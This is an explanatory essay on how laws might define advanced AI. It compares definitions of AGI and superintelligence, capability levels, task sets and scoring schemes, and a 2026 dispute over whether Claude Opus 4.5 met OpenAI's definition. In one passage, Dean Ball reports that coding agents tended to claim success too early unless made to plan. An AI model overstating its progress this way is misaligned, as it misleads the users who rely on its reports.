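# Defining advanced AI as "massively capable systems", and what counts as outperforming humans

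## What a definition of advanced AI has to do

Advanced AI is a loose name for the most capable AI systems, both those now on sale and the stronger ones that companies hope to build. Governments are writing laws for these systems, and each law needs a definition. A company has to know whether the rules apply to its product, and a court hearing a dispute has to answer yes or no. Lawyers use the term "material scope" for the set of things a law applies to. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Jonas Schuett separates material scope from the questions of who must obey the law, where, and from what date.

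"As intelligent as a human" doesn't give a clear threshold for advanced AI, because human intelligence has no accepted definition and AI systems are very good at some things and oddly bad at others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the well-known example of 2024 models that could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". People could reasonably disagree about whether such models had reached human level, depending on which task they used as the test.

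The usual technical term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is no clearer. It roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, but the details vary by author. In 2026 the policy researcher Helen Toner called AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept. Serious people had announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner argues that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it would have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. It improved unevenly, so today's best systems meet some of the definitions and fall well short of others. If a statute used the term, two regulators could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

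### Dropping the human mind, keeping the ability

One way to define advanced AI is by what a system can do, regardless of whether it resembles a person. A massively capable system is an AI system that stands out for its breadth (the range of tasks or fields in which it performs well) and for the level it reaches in them, whatever goes on inside it. The phrase is a description with no official meaning, and "massively" does not imply a specific threshold.

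The closest term to "massively capable systems" is "frontier AI". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used it for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that handle many kinds of task at least as well as the best models of the day. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used an older term, "broadly capable system", for a single algorithm that can do many kinds of task, but didn't state how well it must do them.

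In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Paul Weitzel argues against defining AI by its likeness to humans. Policymakers want to regulate AI because it is powerful, so "human-like" can only be a proxy for power, and he thinks it is a bad one. It is overinclusive because it covers systems the law had no need to cover. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose whole script fitted on a page and a half, persuaded many users that it was intelligent, even some who knew it was a program. The proxy is also underinclusive because it misses machines that may be powerful in ways that people are not. Weitzel suggests that if a songbird had written an IQ test, it might have tested navigation, and humans would have done badly.

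This argument counts against defining advanced AI by its resemblance to humans. It is much weaker against using human performance as a standard, and Weitzel more or less concedes this, since a definition that sets human level as a minimum would not exclude superhuman machines. The two uses are easy to confuse because "thinks like a person" and "does the job better than a person" both mention people, but only the first requires a view about minds.

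*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of how policymakers define AI, sorts definitions by whether they compare AI with humans or with an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal. Researchers preferred definitions based on an ideal. Of the 18 who wrote their own definition, 72% used this kind, and in a second survey of 86 researchers, 65% chose an example of it as the best option offered. In policy documents, 57% of definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Weitzel later found a similar pattern in one hundred policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, of which 36 mention imitation of humans and 32 give no definition. He used different categories, so the two counts cannot show a trend.

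The "human" category in the Krafft study includes both definitions about matching human performance and definitions about imitating human thought. A definition based on outperforming people would therefore be grouped with definitions based on thinking like them. This makes the study's finding weaker evidence against capability definitions than it first appears.

Krafft and colleagues also worried that human-like definitions suit only hypothetical machines and draw attention away from existing ones, such as licence-plate readers. That worry was reasonable in 2019, but it has less force now that some of the hypothetical machines exist. They recommended the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which roughly describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This breadth is useful for defining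 AI in general, but it makes the definition unsuitable for advanced AI. Weitzel examined a close descendant of that wording in the European Union's AI Act and concluded that it includes Minecraft and Microsoft Word. A definition of advanced AI therefore needs some measure of how much a system can do.

### Definitions for building, studying and regulating

The purpose of a definition determines whether it matters that Minecraft counts as AI. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms and found three purposes behind them. Engineers define AI to build it, and want to agree on the goals of their field. Social scientists define it to study its effects. Regulators need a definition they can enforce.

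Maas sorts the terms themselves into four families:

- Form: what kind of intelligence the system has or what design it follows. AGI belongs here, and so does superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all fields. The terms are familiar and do not depend on any engineering method, but people dispute them endlessly and struggle to measure them.
- Development path: how engineers build the system, for instance by copying the brain or by scaling up computing power. A law can then aim at particular techniques, and it ages badly once the field changes technique.
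- Social impact: what the system does to the economy or to society. "Transformative AI" is the standard example. This is close to what people care about, but it may become visible only after the change has happened.
- Critical capabilities: particular abilities that could do great harm or shift power, such as cyberattack or autonomous AI research. These are more concrete, but nobody can be sure of listing all of them in advance.

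Defining advanced AI as "massively capable systems" falls between defining it by its form and defining it by critical capabilities. Like AGI, the concept requires generality and is hard to measure, but it does not require a mind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues firmly that policy should be based on critical capabilities, meaning specific high-stakes abilities. It reasons that abilities will not arrive together, so there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached, and a system could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes. Maas leans the same way on regulation. But the drawbacks Maas lists also suggest an argument for testing general breadth and level, since such a test might still include a system whose dangerous ability nobody thought to list.

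A poorly chosen definition can have serious consequences, as earlier technologies have shown. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law targets a proxy that drifts away from the law's goal. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary chips kept getting faster, so officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", which left a loophole for a Soviet system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

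### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett derived six general requirements for legal definitions from European and American legal principles and from good drafting practice, then tested existing definitions of "AI" against them.

| Requirement | What it demands | Schuett's verdict on definitions of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation | Fail: they include game-playing programs |
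| Not underinclusive | Include every case the law is meant for | Fail: some exclude a self-driving car too poor to recognise pedestrians |
| Precise | Give a clear yes or no in each case | Fail: they lean on vague words such as "intelligence" |
| Understandable | Let non-experts apply it, at least in principle | Debatable |
| Practicable | Let officials decide with little effort, from information they usually have | Debatable: no court could run a Turing test in every case |
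| Flexible | Survive technical progress | Pass |

Some definitions require a system to achieve its goals, so they leave out machines that are dangerous because they fail, such as a faulty self-driving car. Any definition based on high performance has the same gap. That may be acceptable in a law about the most powerful systems, but other laws are then needed to cover dangerous systems that perform badly.

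Schuett concludes from these verdicts that policymakers should not use the word "AI" to set a law's scope. One objection is that courts handle vague words all the time. He answers that some words are vaguer than others, with "AI" near the extreme, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. Another objection is that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the word, but Schuett calls it an "empty shell" there because annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined the proposal's scope.

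He proposes instead to start from the risk and define its causes: how engineers make the system, what people use it for, and what it can do. A drafter can combine these, for example in a rule covering police use of facial recognition trained with one specified method. He rates capabilities well on precision because many have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine can move physical objects.

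Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI's generality could meet the requirements, mainly because he expects it to be too vague. He suggests targeting abilities that might lead to AGI instead, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. His doubt applies just as much to "massively capable", because both the number of tasks a system can do and how well it does them are matters of degree. To decide whether a system qualifies, someone has to choose the tasks, the humans to compare it with, the margin by which it must outperform them, and the test conditions, none of which the phrase "outperforms humans" specifies.

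Maas mentions a further requirement proposed by other scholars, that developers should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the law will cover it. Capability definitions make this difficult, since the surest way to find out what a system can do is to build and test it. No wording will remove every error, so Weitzel advises deciding which kind is less harmful in the field at hand. He would rather include too much when defining autonomous weapons and too little when defining telemarketing.

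### Four systems to try a definition on

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can affect who is held legally responsible. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material, it placed the fault with the makers of the system, whose added components had drawn out the behaviour, rather than with the underlying model.

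Four systems put pressure on different parts of a definition.

The first case is a leading general-purpose model of late 2026, which performs far above most people on many tasks but remains weak on a few. Most drafters would want their definition to include this model, and whether the definition does so depends on how much weight it gives those few tasks.

A program that can only play Go, but beats every human at it, has a high level of capability without breadth. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Such a program fits the description "outperforms humans", but hardly anyone thinks a law on advanced AI should apply to it.

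Developers can train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The small model can pick up much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A test of ability applies to it as to any other model, but a rule that counts the computing power used in training may leave it out. Weitzel warns that any measure based on training compute needs to account for distilled models.

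The hardest case is a large team of agents running on one general model. An agent is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Even if each agent is no more capable than the model, the team may be able to do what no single agent could. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows many smaller interacting systems to count as one. Weitzel found no definition of "system" in any policy he reviewed. He describes a Google research program that prompted a language model to write code, tested the code, and sent back a refined request until the result beat the best known solution to a mathematical puzzle. Without a definition, this could count as one system or three. If a company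 adds a thousand agents to its team, the model stays the same, so a law based only on models would treat the larger team no differently.

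## Definitions that measure what a system can do

Researchers were defining advanced AI by its abilities well before any of those four systems existed, although the early wording still referred to the human brain. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. His definition required AGI to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

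Gubrud's definition sets one condition on a machine's internal design, by comparing it with the brain, and another on the operations it can perform. It would exclude a machine that could run a shipyard with a design simpler than the brain, even though the simpler design wouldn't matter to a navy. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind would drop the comparison with the brain, noting that transformers, the network design behind modern language models, perform well without learning the way humans do.

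Without its comparison to the brain, Gubrud's definition tests whether a machine could do a job in place of a person. But "usable", the definition's word, might mean barely adequate. Most later definitions require the machine to match or beat people.

### A score with no humans in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided the comparison with people altogether. They wanted one measure for humans, dogs, robots and chatbots. IQ would not work, because an IQ score only gives a person's position relative to other people. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and each technical advance would change the population of machines. They therefore looked for an absolute scale, starting from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on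 it. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent.
- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit.
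- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its rewards.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones. They followed Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

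The formula sensibly gives narrow programs low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess but little anywhere else, so its total is very low. A Go program would score low for the same reason.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on when the test stops. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a stopping point by capping each environment's total reward, so the environment determines how much early rewards matter.

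The main drawback, which Legg and Hutter admit, is that testers can only approximate $K$, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the formula does not easily yield a practical test. The value of $K$ also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable choices of language, but a difference of even ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could change which of two agents ranks higher.

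*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. This weighting is a particular problem for regulators, because an environment's simplicity has little to do with its importance. Designing a dangerous virus surely takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so skill at it would barely affect the score. The formula also has no threshold, so a legislator who adopted it would still have to decide what score makes a system advanced.

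### Better than the best brains, or better at paid work

Bostrom (1998) again used humans as the standard, defining superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. He left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, so it could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

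Companies and the scientific community do not meet Bostrom's definition. They can do things no individual can, but Bostrom says they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom allows for networked computers, so the large team of agents is not disqualified by having many parts, but it would have to work as a single intellect and do well in almost every field, including conversation. It is unclear whether a thousand copies of a model passing messages to each other form one intellect, and his definition gives no way to decide. The definition also lacks a test of general wisdom and does not specify how much smarter a system must be to count as "much smarter".

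OpenAI's 2018 charter compares AI with humans across jobs rather than fields, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like its focus on performance and see economic value as a possible measure. But they point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Wages and sales reflect these abilities only indirectly, for example when creativity produces a book that people buy.

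Several words in the charter's definition are open to interpretation. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the money paid in wages. "Humans" could mean average adults or the people who do the job for a living. "Work" could include physical work such as plumbing, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", as Toner notes, and that description doesn't refer to work or autonomy.

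*AGI*, a primer from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines AGI as AI that can do the vast majority of non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months. This definition settles some of these questions by leaving out physical work, setting the standard at experts and specifying how long the projects last. It is also much more demanding than a definition that takes "most" to mean just over half.

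### Levels instead of a line

Morris and colleagues thought a single threshold was a mistake and preferred levels like those for driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss a car's abilities without agreeing on when it becomes "self-driving". They grade AI systems by depth, meaning how well a system performs a task compared with people, and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

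| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
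| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it can be far better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the models Emerging overall. Models have improved greatly since then, but their present level is hard to settle because Morris and colleagues do not supply the standard set of tasks that they say unambiguous grading needs.

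This scheme works well for the Go program, which it can class as Superhuman but narrow. It is less helpful for systems between narrow and general, because it has five grades of depth above ordinary software but only two of breadth. Todd observes in the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* that breadth is continuous, so the point at which a system becomes general enough is ultimately arbitrary. A law would most need precision at this boundary between narrow and general.

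Morris and colleagues also say that a system should qualify once it has demonstrated the required capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys it. This seems right for a regulator who wants to act before a release. It also avoids a problem they see in definitions based on economic effects, which might exclude a highly capable system simply because the law or public opinion keeps it off the market.

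### Adding autonomy

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy, how far a system acts without human direction, out of their definition and treat it as a matter of how people choose to use the system. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, includes it, defining full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Current systems may have one or two of these, but he argues that the combination of all three would allow a machine to replace a person entirely.

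Besides the unevenness of AI abilities, Aguirre gives another reason why "human level" is not a usable threshold: people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work. He therefore uses a series of grades:

- Human-competitive AI does a broad range of tasks at an average human level. In March 2025 he put OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 here.
- Expert-competitive AI does most tasks at a human expert's level, with significant but limited autonomy.
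- Full AGI autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and also learns efficiently and transfers its knowledge to new fields.
- Superintelligence far surpasses humans in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise.

Aguirre admits that no human could meet his standard for full AGI, which is closer to the combined ability of many top experts. He is also inconsistent about what "human level" means in his grades. In his table, he places human-competitive AI at the level of an average human, but in the main text he writes "typical professional", a far higher standard for a task like drafting a contract.

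Including autonomy in the definition creates a problem for regulation. Autonomy depends partly on the product built around a model, so a company might take its system out of the definition by requiring a person to approve each step, and put it back in by removing that requirement, without changing the model's abilities. Aguirre would probably accept this, since he wants the law to encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays under human control. But a law about what a model could do if someone stole it should not depend on whether the company's product requires human approval.

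"Superintelligence" has at least three meanings. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind use it for a general system that outperforms every human on most cognitive tasks, by any margin. Bostrom requires a large margin over the best individuals in practically every field. Aguirre compares the system with human experts collectively. A system that narrowly outperformed the best chemists, lawyers and programmers at their own work, and the best humans at most other cognitive tasks, would meet the first definition but not the other two.

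### The case against counting skills

All these definitions except Legg and Hutter's compare a system's performance with that of people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to treating performance as intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He treats skill as only the output of this process, because with unlimited training data a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task even if it cannot cope with anything new. If two systems play a game equally well, but one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed a million games, Chollet's measure rates the first as more intelligent, provided they started with similar knowledge.

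Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this idea through puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, argues that performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that the benchmark measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The second concern seems reasonable, because in March 2025 Aguirre wrote that OpenAI's o3 had reportedly reached human level on ARC-AGI, yet he listed no existing system as full AGI.

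For a regulator, the choice between measuring capability and measuring learning efficiency depends on whether the concern is present or future ability. A system that needed an enormous amount of data to learn to break into computers is an inefficient learner, but it can still break into them. However, testers can only measure the skills they think to test, and a fast learner may soon acquire others. Learning efficiency is therefore useful to include in a capability definition, though it would be a poor replacement for one.

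Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question the use of humans as the standard. They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess only compared with other humans, since programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write.

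Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem right about the limits. But the dispute is mostly about the word "general", and a statute could avoid that word by listing the tasks it covers.

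They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem applies when every possible problem counts equally, and Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Their measure can also rank systems even if none scores near the top.

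Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. Including those gaps is useful because a definition limited to human tasks would ignore tasks that no person can do, such as some kinds of large-scale calculation. "Outperforms humans" is also a very low bar for such tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but "anything important" in their own definition is just as open-ended. Measuring how fast a system adapts still requires someone to choose what it should adapt to.

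Toner proposes that people stop using AGI as a milestone and name the specific milestone that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She gives a reason to care about each. For example, automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, and human-like adaptability could cause massive, permanent job losses. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, similarly bases policy on specific high-stakes abilities, though Hendrycks has also worked on a definition of AGI built from ten cognitive abilities.

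Named milestones make disagreements easier to find, but they still need a measure. For example, "fully automates AI research" doesn't specify whether the AI must match the median researcher or the best one, or whether research counts as fully automated if a person approves the budget.

### Did Claude Opus 4.5 meet OpenAI's definition?

In January 2026 this became a dispute about a real product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported that the policy writer Dean Ball had called the model basically AGI, or at least said that it met OpenAI's definition. Ball's own essay in Hyperdimensional, *Among the Agents*, more cautiously says that coding agents meet "some definitions" of AGI.

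Ball's evidence was a month of his own work with coding agents, mainly Opus 4.5. He had used them to automate his invoices, replicate three machine-learning papers, build a model to predict US corn yields, and create an agent that trades on prediction markets. He called the agents "infant AGI". He also reported that they could be overconfident, and that they tended to claim success too early unless he had them write careful plans first.

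Cotra disagreed because Opus 4.5 could not do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She did not think better software around the model would be enough to fix this. She thought AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and that this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts at one-off tasks.

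Neither list of examples settles the question. Ball showed that a skilled user could get the agents to do many kinds of work, but he chose and supervised the projects, and OpenAI's definition requires a highly autonomous system. Cotra's vending machine example shows that the model failed at something, but the word "most" in OpenAI's definition allows for failures. The example would be stronger evidence under the definition she quotes from Wikipedia, which requires AI to match people on "virtually all" cognitive tasks. Her point about memory and learning is more persuasive, because those weaknesses affect a large share of jobs.

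Todd reached the same conclusion as Cotra about the models of early 2026. He takes OpenAI's definition to mean that for almost any job, an employer would prefer to hire an AI over a person. This is a strict reading, but it exposes an ambiguity that people in the dispute overlooked, which is whether to count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose an AI does eight out of ten tasks in every job better than the worker but fails badly at the other two. An employer who had to choose one or the other might still hire the person every time. The AI would then meet OpenAI's definition if we count tasks but fall far short of it if we count jobs.

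Cotra saw little value in the argument over AGI and proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a different milestone. This means AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Unlike the DeepMind levels, the milestone depends on deployment, so a model that could run a power station does not count until it is put in charge of one. Cotra sees this as an advantage for forecasting, but the milestone would come far too late for a law meant to apply before such a system exists.

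### A template for "outperforms humans"

Most of these disagreements come from blanks that the definitions leave unfilled. It helps to write the claim out in full: system $S$ outperforms humans $H$ on a share $q$ of tasks $T$, by margin $m$, under conditions $C$. With every test run under conditions $C$, the system qualifies if

$$\frac{\text{number of tasks in } T \text{ where } S \text{ beats } H \text{ by at least } m}{\text{number of tasks in } T} \geq q$$

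If $m$ is zero, matching the humans is enough. A definition based on economic value would give more weight to tasks on which employers spend more, instead of counting all tasks equally. Legg and Hutter's measure does not fit because it has weights and scores but no $H$ or $q$.

| Blank | OpenAI's AGI | DeepMind's Competent AGI | Bostrom's superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$, the system | A highly autonomous system | A general AI system, deployed or not | Any intellect, including networked computers |
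| $H$, the humans | "Humans", not specified | The median adult who has the skill | The best human brains |
| $q$, the share | "Most" | "Most" | "Practically every" |
| $T$, the tasks | Economically valuable work | Cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Fields, including science, wisdom and social skills |
| $m$, the margin | Any lead | None needed | "Much smarter", with no figure |
| $C$, the conditions | Little human direction, otherwise not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

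Setting a numerical margin over human performance can also cause problems, because some tests have a maximum score. Todd describes a definition from the forecasting group AI Futures in which a superintelligence must outperform the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on a test and the best human scores 80, a system would need to score 140, which is impossible on a test marked out of 100.

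An imaginary system might beat the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 cognitive tasks, all of them paid work, and the best human on 30 of those 70. It would be a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but not if it means 90%. Either way, it would fall well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. If it were autonomous enough for OpenAI's definition, and "most" meant more than half, it would meet that definition when compared with the median worker but not with the best one. If work were measured by wages instead of number of tasks, it would fail even the median comparison if the other 30 tasks accounted for 60% of the wages.

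## Which tasks count, and how scores are combined

The example of an imaginary system that beat skilled adults on 70 of 100 tasks assumes that somebody has already divided mental work into 100 tasks. There is no agreed way to do this, and how the work is divided can determine the result.

"Most tasks" has no meaning until someone lists the tasks and gives each one a weight, because dividing the same job differently changes the share of tasks on which an AI system outperforms humans. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of five tasks: recording invoices, checking them against bank statements, running the payroll, chasing late payers and advising the owner. An AI system that is better than the bookkeeper at only the first two outperforms the bookkeeper on 40% of the tasks. If each of those two is split into 100 smaller tasks, by type of supplier and type of account, the same system is better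 at 200 tasks out of 203, or about 99%. If instead only the advice is split, into 500 kinds of question, the share falls below 1%.

Weighting tasks by hours or wages solves this problem, because the pieces of a split task share its original weight. But pilots spend very little time on engine failures, so under weighting by hours, a system that could not handle them would score almost as high as one that could. Weights based on hours also change over time. If AI makes invoices so cheap to process that bookkeepers stop spending time on them, the task loses weight, and doing it well ends up lowering the system's score.

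### Three sources of tasks

A task set is the collection of tasks on which testers compare machines with humans. Testers can draw it from work that employers pay for, a theory of human mental abilities, or existing benchmarks.

Paid work is the natural choice for a definition like OpenAI's, and the US government publishes a catalogue of occupations and their tasks, called O*NET. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields from O*NET or by their share of the economy to track the most advanced models, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately omits government and real estate. Kan and colleagues picked the fields where they expect AI to matter most, which is sensible for tracking progress but makes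 GDPx unsuitable for testing whether AI outperforms people at most work.

Any list of paid work also omits unpaid work, such as looking after an elderly parent, and illegal tasks, such as designing a virus to start a pandemic. A law about dangerous AI would need to cover the ability to design such a virus.

A list of mental abilities avoids this problem, because people use memory and reasoning in everything they do, paid or not. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Definition of AGI*. Their list's main omission, which is deliberate, is specialist know-how. A system could have an excellent memory and reason well without knowing how to draft a patent application.

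Existing benchmarks are the easiest source of tasks because their results already exist, but researchers rarely built them to cover human ability as a whole. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces them to a framework from the 1980s and finds that they were historically meant to show how well a model performs in practical applications. They also cluster around a few kinds of task. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used ranking of AI models, into coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

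All three approaches tend to leave out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. They have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Benchmarks for language models are only starting to cover the physical world. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes an early robotics test on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 in November 2026. Artificial Analysis was already adding harder tasks to the test.

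How much the omission of physical work matters depends on the law. It would matter for a rule about job losses, which would miss nurses, cooks and electricians, but very little for a rule about cyberattacks, because attackers work through computers.

The choice of tasks can also change which system comes first. In the same month, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but judged it bad at software engineering, and Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above it on an index built from other tests.

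### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They turn this into a score from 0% to 100% using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%.

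| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
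| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
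| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information, such as a name heard the day before. People in the field often call this mix of very strong and weak performance "jaggedness". Hendrycks and colleagues describe the memory deficit as a form of "amnesia", since the system has to learn the context again in every conversation.

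Users can partly get around this by pasting everything relevant into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive to run, and the method breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. That is fair, but it also means that how much a zero for memory matters in practice depends on the length of the task, and it may not matter at all for answering one legal question.

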